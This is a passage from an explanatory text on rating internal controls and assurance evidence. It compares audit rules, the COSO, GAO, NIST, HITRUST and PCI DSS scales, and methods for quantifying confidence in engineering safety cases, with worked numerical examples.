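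The 99.8% also depends on the assumption that a bad rule has a mismatch rate of 20%. A rule with a rate of 5% would pass all 25 tests 28% of the time. If a rate of 5% is too high, the auditor still needs the larger samples used for testing controls.

Defenders of the no-credit rule can answer that the average doesn't show the risk at individual companies. If the auditor does the 39 checks, audit risk is about 3.4% at companies where the payment rule works and about 11.4% where it fails, which averages to 5%, as planned. That average may satisfy an investor who owns shares in hundreds of companies, but a bank that has lent most of its money to one of them would want to know whether the payment rule works there.

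Giving controls credit for their design would also change how companies behave. If auditors reduced their checks whenever a payment rule looked good on paper, companies could save audit fees by writing better manuals, and managers would have less reason to read the invoices. The 80% share of well-designed rules that work comes from companies that expect auditors to test their controls, so it may fall if auditors stop testing. If it fell to 50% and an auditor still relied on the old figure, the average audit risk would be about 7.4%.

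Wrongly denying credit also tends to cost less than wrongly giving it. In the example, the 16 additional checks reduce the average audit risk from 5% to 2.2%. If a missed error costs readers $450,000, that is worth $12,600, or about $790 per check. Most invoices cost much less to check. But if each check required a trip to a distant warehouse, giving some credit for design could be cheaper.

The no-credit rule is reasonable for routine payments, because an auditor who wants to give credit can usually justify it with a few dozen tests. The objection to the rule is stronger when good tests are expensive or impossible. The auditor then can't easily replace an uncertain 80% figure with a better one, and treating it as zero may lead to a lot of extra work.

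International auditors initially expect a well-designed control to work, which helps them decide whether testing it is worthwhile. An auditor who expects a control to fail would usually go straight to direct checks.

An auditor who gives a company's payment rule no credit has only decided not to rely on it without tests. There may still be an 80% chance that the rule stops false bills, so the company would be wrong to abolish it because of the auditor's decision. Some rating scales let the auditor prevent this misunderstanding by recording the design as good and the operation as not tested.

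## Scales that record design and evidence separately

The assessor of the repaired payment rule wants to record that the design is good and that nobody has tested the operation, but some reporting forms don't have room for both statements. The main frameworks differ in how many questions assessors must answer about a control and what they should write when the evidence is missing or too weak.

### COSO and the Green Book

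Companies in many countries assess their controls against a framework from the Committee of Sponsoring Organizations of the Treadway Commission (COSO). COSO's *Internal Control* (2013) sets out 17 principles and five components of internal control, such as risk assessment and monitoring. A company can call its system effective only if every component and relevant principle is "present and functioning". A component or principle is "present" if it exists in the system's design and implementation, and "functioning" if it continues to exist in the system's operation. The five components must also work together to reduce the risk of missing an objective to an acceptable level.

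"Present and functioning" covers both design and operation, but managers may report a single conclusion about the two. In one of COSO's example evaluations, managers conclude that a component is not present and functioning because two of its principles have major deficiencies. Someone who reads only that conclusion can't tell whether the company never set up what the principles require or set it up and then neglected it.

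GAO adapted COSO's principles for the US government in its Green Book, but has managers assess design, implementation and operation separately. Managers decide whether each principle is effective, then each component, then the whole system. If any principle is ineffective, so are its component and the whole system. The head of each executive agency must also state every year whether the agency's controls comply with the law, and report any material weaknesses with a plan for correcting them.

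This way of adding up results is strict. Suppose all 17 principles are sound at an agency, but assessors wrongly fail a sound principle 2% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that they fail at least one is

1 − 0.98^17 = 29%.

Both frameworks allow judgment, so a trivial fault need not decide the result. Under COSO, only a major deficiency prevents a company from calling its system effective. GAO has managers weigh each deficiency by the size of its likely effect, the chance of that effect occurring, and the deficiency's nature, such as whether it may involve fraud. Managers also consider deficiencies together, since several may be related.

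GAO's three kinds of deficiency are all faults in the control, so none of them fits when the only evidence is a file of initialed forms. To record that case accurately, the assessor would have to add an entry such as "operation not determined".

### NIST's two findings

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) writes security standards for US federal computer systems. The current edition of its assessment guide, SP 800-53A, is NIST (2022), with a patch release from November 2023. *Assessing Security Requirements for Controlled Unclassified Information* (Ross and Pillitteri, 2024) contains similar procedures, derived from SP 800-53A, for contractors and other outside organisations that hold sensitive government information.

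These procedures split each requirement into short statements that an assessor can judge one at a time. For example, a requirement on administrator accounts has three:

- The organisation has defined who may have such an account.
- Only those people have one.
- They use an ordinary account for work that has nothing to do with security.

At the example company, the finance director has the administrator password for the payment software. If the company never decided who should have it, the first statement is false and the rules are at fault. If it decided that only the software administrator should have it, the first statement is true and the second is false. A single grade for "access control" would not show which of these happened.

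Assessors gather evidence by examining documents, systems and activities, by interviewing people, and by testing, which means running a mechanism or activity under set conditions and comparing the actual result with the expected one. The PCAOB ranks its four kinds of test by how much evidence they ordinarily produce, but Ross and Pillitteri let organisations choose which methods to use and do not expect any particular number of them. This makes the procedures easy to adapt, but two assessors can reach the same finding after very different amounts of work.

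For each statement, the assessor records "satisfied" if the evidence shows a fully acceptable result, or "other than satisfied" if there may be something wrong with the control or the assessor could not get enough information to decide. NIST's *Assessing Security and Privacy Controls in Federal Information Systems and Organizations* (2014), the edition that the current guide replaced, had the same rule.

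The rule prevents an assessor from turning a lack of information into a pass. It has much the same effect as the auditors' no-credit rule, but it also puts broken controls and unproven ones under one label. Suppose 20 of an agency's 100 findings are "other than satisfied". If 15 are broken controls and 5 are controls that nobody could assess, the agency mainly needs repairs. If 5 are broken and 15 couldn't be assessed, it mainly needs better records or more access for the assessor. A summary that gives only the total would be identical in both cases.

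The 2014 edition dealt with this in the text of the report. Assessors had to explain why they lacked information, and to identify which parts of the control had failed and which they could not assess. Organisations could also divide unfavourable findings into subcategories by severity, but that would not separate failed controls from unassessed ones. Unassessed controls need their own subcategory because any weakness in them could be harmless or disastrous.

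### How hard the assessor looked

In NIST's method, each examination, interview or test also has a depth, meaning how closely the assessor looks, and a coverage, meaning how many items and which ones. Both directly affect the strength of the evidence. *800-53a*, an unofficial summary of the current guide, lists three levels for each: basic, focused and comprehensive. A comprehensive test requires substantial knowledge of the system's internal workings, including material such as source code. Comprehensive coverage requires a large enough sample, plus any especially important items. Together they can support the conclusion that a control is working as intended "on an ongoing and consistent basis".

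Two assessors may both write "satisfied" after doing very different amounts of testing. One enters two payments of $9,000 to the same supplier and sees the software hold the second. The other also reads the program that calculates the 30-day total and tests it with credit notes, changed limits and payments from the branch office. The second assessor has much better reason for the finding, but readers can see this only if the report gives the depth and coverage beside it. That information is lost if someone copies only the findings into a summary for the board.

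Under the 2014 edition, assessors who reused earlier results had to record the date and type of the original assessment, because a result becomes less credible as the system and its surroundings change. A "satisfied" rating from three years ago may therefore be weak evidence of how the control works today, even if the original test was comprehensive. Assessors also could not use an organisation's self-assessment where the current assessment required more independence.

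### HITRUST's weighted scores

HITRUST, an organisation that certifies companies' security, awards points for five aspects of a control, which its scoring guide calls maturity levels (HITRUST, 2023). The first three are whether a policy requires the control, whether a procedure explains how to carry it out, and whether the company has implemented it. The other two are whether the company measures how the control performs and whether it deals with the problems it finds. A control can earn 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the points for each level.

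The levels have different weights. *HITRUST scoring 101*, a guide by the accounting firm Wipfli, lists implementation as 40% of the total. An earlier version gives the weights from before HITRUST changed them in 2020. The last two columns below apply the current weights to two invented extreme cases.

| Level | Weight before 2020 | Weight since 2020 | Perfect documents, nothing in place | Fully in place, nothing else |
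|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | 25 | 15 | 15 | 0 |
| Procedure | 25 | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Implemented | 25 | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| Measured | 15 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Managed | 10 | 15 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 100 | 35 | 40 |

Under the old weights, the control that existed only on paper would have scored 50 and the one in daily use 25. The new weights put the control in daily use ahead, but by only five points, even though the paper one protects nobody. A customer has to look at the five ratings to tell the two controls apart. According to the assessment firm Linford & Company, only the implementation score counts in the i1, one of HITRUST's lighter assessments. Documents still matter there, but assessors do not score them separately.

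HITRUST also averages scores within a level. It gives the example of two data centres with different procedures for maintaining fire extinguishers. One procedure scores 75% and the other 0%, for an average of 37.5%. This falls in the 33% to 65% range, which HITRUST calls "partially compliant" and awards 50% of the points. The combined rating doesn't show that one data centre is mostly in order and the other has almost nothing, so a reader might think both have half-finished procedures.

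HITRUST sets minimum conditions that evidence must meet, rather than scoring the strength of the evidence as a separate level. A new or repaired control must operate for 90 days before testing, so the example company's software hold, which started on October 1, would not be ready for testing until December 30. The assessor can rely on tests by the company's own staff that are at most 90 days old, and on other outside audits that are up to a year old.

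The minimum sample size depends on how often a control runs. For the 600 held payments, HITRUST requires at least 25 tests. If a manager skipped one payment in ten, 25 random tests would find no deviation about 7% of the time. For fewer than 50 items, the minimum is three tests. If there were only 40 held payments and she skipped 20 of them, three random tests would miss the problem 11.5% of the time. HITRUST requires assessors to document their samples and results, but a reader cannot tell from the score how many tests they ran.

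### "Not tested" in payment-card assessments

Businesses that handle payment cards follow a security standard called PCI DSS. The PCI Security Standards Council's *PCI DSS v4.0 ROC Template*, the form for assessors' reports, allows one of four findings for each detailed requirement: "in place", "not applicable", "not tested" or "not in place". The assessor must use the same finding in the full report and the shorter accompanying attestation, so a requirement marked "not tested" in the report cannot be marked "in place" in the attestation.

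"Not applicable" means that a requirement doesn't apply, as when a shop has no wireless network to secure. "Not tested" means that nobody checked, so the shop may have a wireless network that is insecure. The two can look similar on a form because neither records a fault. For partial assessments, the PCI Security Standards Council has assessors state in both documents which requirements they tested and which they did not. It also warns that versions 3.2.1 and 4.0 of the standard have different rules on whether a company can be compliant despite a "not tested" entry. Readers therefore need to know which version the assessor used to tell how the entry affects the overall result.

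Detailed forms take time to fill in. When the PCI Security Standards Council released a new template for version 4.0.1, it acknowledged complaints that the previous one took too long to complete, required redundant information and produced very large reports (*PCI SSC Releases ROC Template for PCI DSS v4.0.1*). If a form has too many entries, a busy assessor may be tempted to paste the same text for each control, which would make the extra detail worthless.

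The table applies three of these scales to the four states that the payment rule can be in.

| State of the payment rule | Green Book | NIST | Payment-card template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shown to work | Operating effectively | Satisfied | In place |
| Shown to fail | Deficiency in operation | Other than satisfied | Not in place |
| Not tested | No entry of its own | No finding | Not tested |
| Tested, with evidence too weak to decide | No entry of its own | Other than satisfied, with an explanation | No entry of its own |

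None of the three scales has a separate finding for every state. NIST's scale uses the same finding for weak evidence and for failure. The payment-card template has a separate finding for untested controls, but no obvious one for a test that was inconclusive.

### Three ways to combine two grades

Boards often want one number for each control. Suppose an assessor gives the repaired payment rule 5 out of 5 for its design and 1 out of 5 for the evidence that it operates. There are three simple ways to report this.

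| Method | Result | What a reader may wrongly infer |
|---|---|---|
| Average the grades | 3 | The manager catches a fair number of false bills |
| Take the lower grade | 1 | The rule is a bad one and the company should replace it |
| Report both | Design 5, evidence 1 | Little, if the report explains the two scales |

The average misleads most because it may describe an impossible situation. Suppose the company receives 20 false bills a year, each for $15,000. If the manager checks every bill, she stops 95% of them, so one gets through and the company loses $15,000. If she never checks, all 20 get through and it loses $300,000. A director who reads "3 out of 5" as "stops about 60%" would expect eight false bills to get through and a loss of $120,000, which is far from the loss in either case. He might decide that the company can accept that loss and leave the rule untested.

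The same average can also come from very different controls. On two five-point scales, five of the 25 possible pairs of grades average 3. For example, a control might get 1 for design and 5 for evidence because people demonstrably operate it as designed, but it would not stop a false bill. The company needs a new rule and would waste money on more tests. A control with a good design and weak evidence can have the same average, but in that case the company needs the tests.

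Averaging can also let a company raise its result by rewriting a rule without finding out whether anyone follows it. A company with a design grade of 3 and an evidence grade of 1 has an average of 2. If the rewritten rule earns a design grade of 5, the average rises to 3. Under the lower-grade method, the result stays at 1 until the company produces better evidence.

The lower grade is a better single number than the average for deciding whether to rely on a control, because neither good design nor diligent operation can make up for the lack of the other. But the lower grade loses even more detail than the average. Nine of the 25 pairs have 1 as their lower grade, so a reader who sees only that 1 still has to ask what is wrong.

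Taking the lowest grade is also harder to defend across a whole set of controls. *800-53a* notes that one or even several controls may fail without affecting the protection an organisation needs. For instance, the warehouse's check on deliveries can stop false bills for goods even when the payment manager lapses, but a rule that grades the whole system by its worst control would ignore that check.

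Reporting both grades avoids most of these problems if the evidence scale is clearly defined. If "evidence 5" means strong evidence that the rule works, "evidence 1" could mean either that tests showed the rule to fail or that nobody tested it. If "evidence 5" means strong evidence for any finding, a rule graded 5 for both design and evidence could be one that an auditor has conclusively shown nobody follows. The safest report therefore has three entries: the design grade, the finding on operation (works, fails or not determined), and the strength of the evidence for that finding. The entry for the payment rule would be "design 5, operation not determined, evidence 1".

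### Whether two assessors would agree

A scale is less useful if the result depends on who fills it in. Scales that group scores into ranges, such as HITRUST's, can magnify small disagreements near the boundaries. Suppose a requirement has three parts and the company has put two of them in place everywhere. Its score of 67% counts as "mostly compliant" and earns 75% of the points for implementation. If a second assessor thinks only one part is in place, the score falls to 33%, which counts as "partially compliant" and earns 50%. Since implementation is worth 40 points, the disagreement over one part changes the total by 10 points.

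An organisation can measure agreement by giving two assessors the same files, but the simple percentage of matching findings can be deceptive. In an invented example, each assessor marks 90 of 100 controls "satisfied" and 10 "other than satisfied", and they agree on 86 of the 100. That looks good. But if they had handed out the same marks at random, they would still have agreed on about

0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%.

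Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for this by dividing the improvement over chance by the largest improvement possible:

(0.86 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.22.

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. In this example, each assessor reports ten unfavourable findings, but only three appear on both lists. The company would therefore repair largely different controls depending on which assessor it hired.

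Scoring design and evidence separately can help show why two assessors rated a control differently. If both give the design a 5 but differ on the evidence, they can compare which documents they saw. If each gives only an overall score, such as a 3 and a 4, they first have to work out whether they disagree about the rule, the manager or the records.

### Coloured risk matrices

Assessors often present their results in a risk matrix, a grid that plots the likelihood of harm against its size. Green squares mark small risks, amber medium and red large. GAO's first two factors for weighing a deficiency, impact and likelihood, fit such a grid, though GAO does not require one.

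The main objection is that the colours can rank risks in the wrong order. Suppose a matrix counts a likelihood below 10% as low and one above 50% as high. A loss between $10,000 and $100,000 is medium, and anything larger is high. The matrix marks a low likelihood of a high loss amber and a high likelihood of a medium loss red. A 9% chance of losing $900,000 is then amber, with an expected loss of $81,000. A 60% chance of losing $20,000 is red, but its expected loss is only $12,000. A board that dealt with red risks first would start with the smaller one.

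Risks in the same square can also differ greatly. If medium likelihood runs from 10% to 50%, an 11% chance of losing $11,000 falls in the same square as a 49% chance of losing $99,000, even though the second expected loss is about 40 times the first.

Defenders of the matrix can reply that it is meant for a first sorting, when nobody has figures precise enough to multiply. It gets managers to discuss likelihood and harm separately, and a board may reasonably care about more than expected loss. These are good reasons to use a matrix to choose what to examine more closely, but weaker reasons to use it to divide a budget. An assessor who has estimates like the ones above can easily write them in the squares.

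Weak evidence causes a different problem, which better boundaries between the colours would not solve. An assessor who does not know whether the manager reads the invoices has little basis for choosing a likelihood, and may settle on "medium" because it seems cautious. The payment rule then gets the same amber rating as controls that auditors have tested thoroughly and found mediocre. A more accurate chart would show the risk as a bar across all the likelihoods the evidence allows, from the column for a manager who checks every invoice to the column for one who checks none.

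## How safety cases separate the argument from confidence in it

Engineers who build medical devices, railways and oil platforms can use the structured argument of a safety case to explain how several protections work together, and what happens to the conclusion if the evidence for one of them is poor. A bar on a risk chart can't show either of these, though it can show how uncertain an assessor is about one payment rule.

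According to Graydon and Holloway's review for NASA, *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (2016), an official UK committee observed in the 1970s that detailed safety rules encouraged employers to comply without thinking and were often soon out of date. The UK later adopted safety cases, in which operators assess the hazards themselves, choose the protections and explain why these are enough.

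### Claims, argument and evidence

A claim in a safety case is a statement about the system that can be true or false. Evidence consists of observations, measurements or experiments, and the argument is the reasoning that leads from the evidence to the main claim.

*A New Approach to Creating Clear Safety Arguments* (Hawkins, Kelly and colleagues, 2011) uses a hypothetical insulin pump as an example. The example's main claim is that the pump is adequately safe for routine use. Five smaller claims support it, each stating that the design adequately reduces one risk: low blood sugar, high blood sugar, electric shock, infection, or an allergic reaction to the materials.

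Too much insulin causes low blood sugar, so engineers divide that claim again. The pump may deliver too much in its steady background dose, in an extra dose at a meal, or during priming before use. They keep dividing claims until they reach ones they can support directly. For the meal dose, they might request 100 doses and measure what comes out.

The conclusion can be false even if every smaller claim is true. For example, if the engineers forgot that the battery can overheat, all five claims could be true and the pump could still burn patients.

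### One argument about risk and another about confidence

Engineers have often combined the argument that a system is safe with the reasons for confidence in that argument. For example, the claim that a pump gives the right dose may appear alongside claims that the testers were well trained and that the company kept its documents in order. Hawkins and colleagues found that such arguments became long and rambling, with material that engineers added "just in case". Reviewers could then easily overlook a missing step.

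They proposed two linked arguments instead. The safety argument contains only claims about the system and how it reduces the risk from each hazard. The confidence argument gives the reasons for trusting the safety argument. Engineers mark each place where the safety argument depends on an unproved assertion and attach a piece of the confidence argument there.

| What the engineers assert | Example from the pump | What they have to justify |
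|---|---|---|
| The smaller claims are enough for the larger one | If the pump controls all five hazards, it is safe | Why working through the hazards is a sound method |
| The background information is right | The list of hazards is complete | How they compiled the list, and for which patients and settings |
| The evidence supports the claim | Test results show that the meal dose is correct | Why this kind of test suits the claim, and whether the testers followed the procedure |

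Engineers have to justify both the trustworthiness and the appropriateness of their evidence. Test results are untrustworthy if somebody altered them or the testers used the wrong version of the software. They are inappropriate if the tests could not have exposed the problem. These faults correspond roughly to unverified and weak evidence. Hawkins and colleagues consider trustworthiness generally easier to defend than appropriateness.

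### Finding, recording and reducing an assurance deficit

An assurance deficit is a gap in knowledge that prevents full confidence in a safety argument. Engineers find deficits by going through the assertions one at a time and asking what they don't know about each. Suppose one assertion is that the pump's software always returns a dose, but nobody has checked the code for loops that never end. The engineers record this gap beside the assertion. The missing check might support the assertion or reveal a loop that disproves it.

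Hawkins and colleagues list four ways to reduce a deficit, which in this case could mean:

- changing the design, by adding a hardware backup that takes over if the software hangs
- changing the operation, by limiting the pump to hospital wards where nurses would notice
- changing the safety argument, by adding an independent source of evidence
- collecting more evidence for the confidence argument, such as tests that cover more of the code

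The first two make the pump safer even if nobody finds out whether the loop exists. Some deficits will remain, because engineers could collect evidence forever. To accept a deficit, they have to show that the cost of reducing it would be out of proportion to the risk. They can argue that unfavourable evidence is unlikely to exist, that the safety argument depends little on the gap, or both.

For example, the pump's design documents have two deficits. First, a word processor might have corrupted the text. The engineers accept this because nobody has reported such faults in the program, and because tests of the finished pump would reveal an error in the documents. Second, patients might alter their pumps, so that the documents no longer describe them. The engineers accept this because there are no reports of tampering, and because the pump's own checks would very probably detect it.

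In each case the second reason is better. An absence of reports is weak evidence if patients who tamper with their pumps don't say so. But the second reason also needs support, because somebody has to test whether the pump detects tampering.

Engineers should also look for deficits that several lines of argument share. If two teams test the pump against the same faulty design document, their agreement doesn't show that the document is right. Hawkins and colleagues reported that separating the arguments made them clearer and shortened the safety argument, but this was based on preliminary experience, not a controlled comparison with other methods.

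### Evidence that separates a claim from its denial

*Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) sets stricter conditions for both argument and evidence. The smaller claims should guarantee the larger one, as in a proof. For the pump, the engineers would have to add a claim that the list of hazards is complete and support it separately. Evidence should also distinguish between a claim and its denial, not just fit the claim.

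To measure this, engineers can use what philosophers call a confirmation measure. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, give one that they attribute to Keynes:

log [*P*(*C*|*E*) / *P*(*C*)]

Here *P*(*C*) is the probability of the claim before seeing the evidence, and *P*(*C*|*E*) is its probability afterwards. The result is zero if the evidence changes nothing and negative if it counts against the claim. Another measure, from the wartime codebreakers Good and Turing, compares how likely the evidence is if the claim is true and if it is false:

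log [*P*(*E*|*C*) / *P*(*E*|not *C*)]

The table applies both measures, using base-10 logarithms, to the invented evidence about the payment manager. The claim is that she reads the invoices, and the assessor initially gives it a 50% probability.

| Evidence | Likelihood if she reads them | Likelihood if she doesn't | Keynes | Good and Turing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A complete set of initials | 95% | 90% | 0.01 | 0.02 |
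| An unchecked list of refused payments | 60% | 40% | 0.08 | 0.18 |
| A list known to be genuine | 60% | 3% | 0.28 | 1.30 |

A low score on the Keynes measure can mean that the evidence is weak or that the assessor was already confident. A rise in confidence from 90% to 99% scores just 0.04, although it removes nine-tenths of the remaining doubt. The Good and Turing measure gives the same rise 1.04. From a starting point of 50%, even absolute proof would score only 0.30 on the Keynes measure, so the 0.26 for a rise to 90%, which Bloomfield and Rushby call "rather lukewarm", is close to the maximum.

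Extensive evidence can score zero if no one has shown that it applies to the current system. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a test oracle, which testers use to decide whether each result is correct. Engineers have validated the oracle extensively on the previous version of a system, but the requirements have changed a little since then, and the old results don't show whether the oracle is correct for the changed requirements. Without knowing more about the changes and the oracle, Bloomfield and Rushby score this evidence at zero. That is reasonable for the changed requirements alone, but it seems slightly harsh for the oracle as a whole, because an oracle that had failed the old validation would be less likely to work now.

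Evidence can also support a different claim from the one that matters. During the Second World War, the US Army Air Force wanted to know where to add armour to its planes. Returning planes had 1.73 bullet holes per square foot in the fuselage and 1.11 in the engine. Because the data left out planes that had been shot down, these figures showed where a plane could be hit and still return, rather than where it most needed armour. The statistician Abraham Wald concluded that the armour should go where the returning planes had fewer holes. Assurance 2.0 therefore separates the claim about what somebody measured from the claim engineers want to infer from it.

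Repeating the same kind of test adds less and less confidence. Suppose tests have already raised confidence in a claim to 80%, and another test of the same kind would pass 99% of the time if the claim is true and 95% of the time if it is false. A pass then raises confidence only to about 81%. If a static analysis, which examines the code without running it, would come back clean 95% of the time if the claim is true and 20% of the time if it is false, a clean result raises confidence from 80% to 95%.

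Strong evidence can still leave a claim unlikely. *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2022) describes a medical test that detects every case of a disease but also gives a positive result for 10% of healthy people. If 1% of the population has the disease, a positive result raises a person's probability of having it from 1% to about 9%. If the starting probability were 50%, the same result would raise it to 91%. The Good and Turing measure of the evidence's strength is 1.0 in both cases. Engineers therefore need to assess both the strength of the evidence and their confidence in the claim.

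### Defeaters and residual doubts

A defeater is a recorded reason to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence or a step in the argument. If the testers used last year's software, their results no longer justify the claim about the pump. Philosophers call this an undercutting defeater. If the pump gave a double dose in one test, the result contradicts the claim, which they call a rebutting defeater.

Engineers have to answer each defeater, change the system or the argument, or accept what remains as residual doubt. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a claim that a system "passed N tests". A critic could object that almost any unreliable system will eventually pass 1,000 tests if nobody counts the failures in between. The engineers then have to claim more precisely that the system passed 1,000 tests in succession and that they observed no other failures. The defeater stands if their records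 don't support the revised claim.

People who write a safety case usually want the system to pass, so they may not look hard for objections. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest asking another team to argue that the system is unsafe. That team would need only one strong objection to succeed, whereas the original team has to defend every step.

The search should continue until no credible doubt remains that would change the decision. This is a demanding standard, and meeting it depends on how well the searchers can imagine what might go wrong. Some doubts will remain even after a good search. For example, engineers may design a system to survive two faults and have good reason to expect no more than two on any mission, but a third is still possible.

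Engineers judge each residual doubt by how likely it is to matter and how much harm it could cause. They must address any doubt that poses too much risk on its own. They can accept smaller doubts but should count them, because ten unresolved static analysis warnings might be tolerable when a hundred would not be. Other doubts, such as warnings about code style, are harmless in any number. These judgments may still be wrong, but a reviewer can see who made them and why.

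### How doubt accumulates

Suppose a conclusion needs five claims to be true, and engineers are 95% confident in each. The doubt about each claim is 5%. At worst, these doubts never overlap, so that at most one claim is false at a time. The probability that all five are true is then

1 − (5 × 0.05) = 0.75.

This minimum holds whether or not the claims are independent. If they are independent, the probability is 0.95^5, or about 0.77. If all the doubts have the same cause, so that the claims are true or false together, the probability is 0.95.

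| Number of claims, each at 95% | Guaranteed minimum | If independent | If all true or false together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.95 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| 20 | 0 | 0.36 | 0.95 |

With 20 claims, the engineers can't guarantee any level of confidence in the conclusion, even though they are fairly sure of each claim. To guarantee 95% confidence in the conclusion, they would need 99% confidence in each of five claims, or 99.75% in each of 20. A reviewer who reads the claims one by one and finds each convincing could easily miss how the small doubts add up.

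The calculation also assumes that the five claims are enough to support the conclusion. If the engineers are only 90% sure that their list of hazards is complete, the additional 10% of doubt lowers the guaranteed minimum to 0.65.

### Formulas for different kinds of argument

Bloomfield and Rushby used to recommend these two calculations, the sum of doubts and the product of confidence, but in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (2025) they no longer do so for general use. Both calculations give lower confidence as a safety case grows, whatever the argument, so a thorough case with many claims always scores badly. They now choose the formula according to why the argument has several claims.

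How to combine confidence in separate claims depends on how the claims support the conclusion. Suppose tests give 95% confidence that a program has no unreachable code, and static analysis gives 90%. If the two methods fail independently, both are wrong 0.05 × 0.10 of the time, or 0.5%, so the combined confidence is 99.5%. When each claim covers a separate set of circumstances, the combined confidence is an average weighted by the risk in each. When claims build on one another, each probability assumes that the earlier claims are true, and the combined confidence is the product of the probabilities. In an example from an AI safety case, staff detect an attack, revise the safety case and take the system offline. Confidence in these steps is 48%, 81% and 56%, which gives about 22% overall.

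The table gives Bloomfield and Rushby's results for three claims with confidence of 0.90, 0.85 and 0.80.

| How the claims are related | Calculation | Confidence in the conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| All must be true, relation unknown | Sum of doubts | 0.55 |
| All must be true, independent | Product | 0.61 |
| Each builds on the last | 0.90 × 0.89 × 0.95 | 0.76 |
| Separate circumstances with 50%, 30% and 20% of the risk | Weighted average | 0.865 |
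| Same conclusion, evidence overlaps completely | Highest of the three | 0.90 |
| Same conclusion, independent evidence | Product of doubts | 0.997 |

In the third row, 0.89 and 0.95 are the probabilities of the second and third claims, given that the earlier ones are true.

Depending on the formula, the same three figures can give a result anywhere from 0.55 to 0.997. An engineer who wants a system approved could pick a favourable formula, so a reviewer should check the relation between the claims before the result. Bloomfield and Rushby treat this relation as a separate claim that needs its own support, and multiply the result by the confidence in that claim.

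That multiplication can produce an odd answer. If engineers are 90% confident that the tests and static analysis are independent enough, the 99.5% falls to about 89.5%. This is less than the 95% from the tests alone, so adding good evidence has apparently reduced confidence. Bloomfield and Rushby take the figure to mean that the second method adds little. But if the two methods overlap completely, the tests still justify 95%. Using that figure for the remaining 10% gives

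(0.9 × 99.5%) + (0.1 × 95%) = 99.05%.

The weighted average works well when exactly one of the circumstances will occur, such as driving by day or by night. Bloomfield and Rushby also apply it to hazards, where it needs more care. In their example, three groups of hazards carry 60%, 30% and 10% of the risk, and confidence in the claims about them is 90%, 95% and 80%. The weighted average is 90.5%, which measures how much of the concern the engineers have removed. The probability that all three claims are true is only 68% if the claims are independent.

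### The NASA review of numerical methods

Graydon and Holloway reviewed 12 techniques from 15 papers for calculating confidence in a safety case. Five used Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of how the probability of one statement depends on others. Six used theories of evidence that record belief and uncertainty separately, and one used weighted averages. Usually, the only support offered for a technique was that it gave a plausible answer in one example.

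Graydon and Holloway first tried to reproduce each example. They then changed it, often to an extreme, to see whether the answer still made sense. They kept the original weights and formulas where possible, to avoid being accused of misusing a technique. They found implausible results for nine of the 12 techniques. Two of the others had no worked example to reproduce, and the third had an unsuitable one. Bloomfield and Rushby later wrote that all 12 could give implausible results, which goes further than the review.

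Six techniques let good evidence hide bad evidence. In one example, a system had 21 hazards, and the evidence for the safety claim scored 0.801. When Graydon and Holloway made the evidence about one hazard almost entirely unfavourable, the score fell only to 0.765, and the technique still rated the argument as acceptable. An engineer who trusted the score might never investigate the hazard.

The results of three techniques depended on how the engineers divided the hazards. When Graydon and Holloway combined 19 well-controlled hazards into one, the score fell from 0.765 to 0.079, although the system and the evidence about it had not changed.

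In another technique, confidence that the hazard list was complete had little effect on the result. With 85% confidence in the list, confidence that the system was safe was 89.5%. With 99.9% confidence in the list, it was 90.0%. With 0.1%, it was still 86.4%, which is too high for someone who has almost no confidence in the list.

A questionnaire for judging hazard logs can give very high confidence in a log that incompetent engineers wrote and verified. It asks whether different people wrote and verified the log, whether there are records of who attended the workshops, and whether there is information on their competence. Graydon and Holloway imagined two engineers with a long record of incompetence who worked independently and attended every workshop. All the answers could be yes, since a record of incompetence is information on competence.

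The direct evidence for the techniques was limited. In one experiment, 31 master's students judged arguments on a five-point scale. The technique's answers typically differed from theirs by about one point, roughly as much as the students' own answers changed when they judged the same argument again. But the researchers seem to have used the same student judgements to adjust the technique and to test it. In a survey about another technique, 13 of 21 safety experts agreed that it would make assessments more accurate, but they had no data on whether it did.

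Graydon and Holloway advised against using any of the techniques to decide whether a critical system may enter service until there is better evidence that they work. They did not claim the underlying probability theories were wrong. Researchers could test whether different assessors get similar results from the same argument, whether unimportant changes in wording or structure affect the results, and whether systems with low scores have more accidents. The last test would be the most convincing, but it would be difficult because accidents are rare and companies generally keep their safety cases confidential.

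### Replies to the review

Bloomfield and Rushby reply that the older techniques relied on one number for too much. In Assurance 2.0, people first decide whether the argument is sound, and they calculate confidence only if it is. The system with one badly supported hazard would fail the first step, however good the evidence about the other 20. Someone who distrusted the hazard list would also have to stop at that step.

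Their formula also gives the hazard list more influence. When engineers are 90% confident in the claims about individual hazards, confidence in the system is 76.5% if they are 85% confident in the list, 89.9% if they are 99.9% confident in it, and below 0.1% if they are 0.1% confident in it.

Bloomfield and Rushby are less convincing on how to divide the hazards. If engineers have 95% confidence in one claim and 50% in another, the average is 72.5%. If they split the first claim into ten claims at 95% each, the average rises to 90.9%. Bloomfield and Rushby call this contrived, because real arguments divide naturally and confidence in the smaller claims would change. A better answer is to weight the claims by risk. If the ten smaller claims together keep half the weight, the result stays at 72.5%. The engineers then need a sound basis for the weights, which Graydon and Holloway found missing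 from the papers they reviewed.

Another response is to score each claim for belief, disbelief and uncertainty, with the three values adding up to one. An untested payment rule would score 0 for belief, 0 for disbelief and 1 for uncertainty. A rule with equally strong evidence for and against it would score 0.5, 0.5 and 0. A single probability of 50% could describe either rule, so the three values are better for deciding whether to collect evidence or resolve a conflict. But Graydon and Holloway found that good evidence could hide bad evidence in two techniques of this kind. Bloomfield and Rushby's 2025 report accepts such methods as plausible for judging how well evidence supports a claim, but considers them unsuitable for the rest of the argument.

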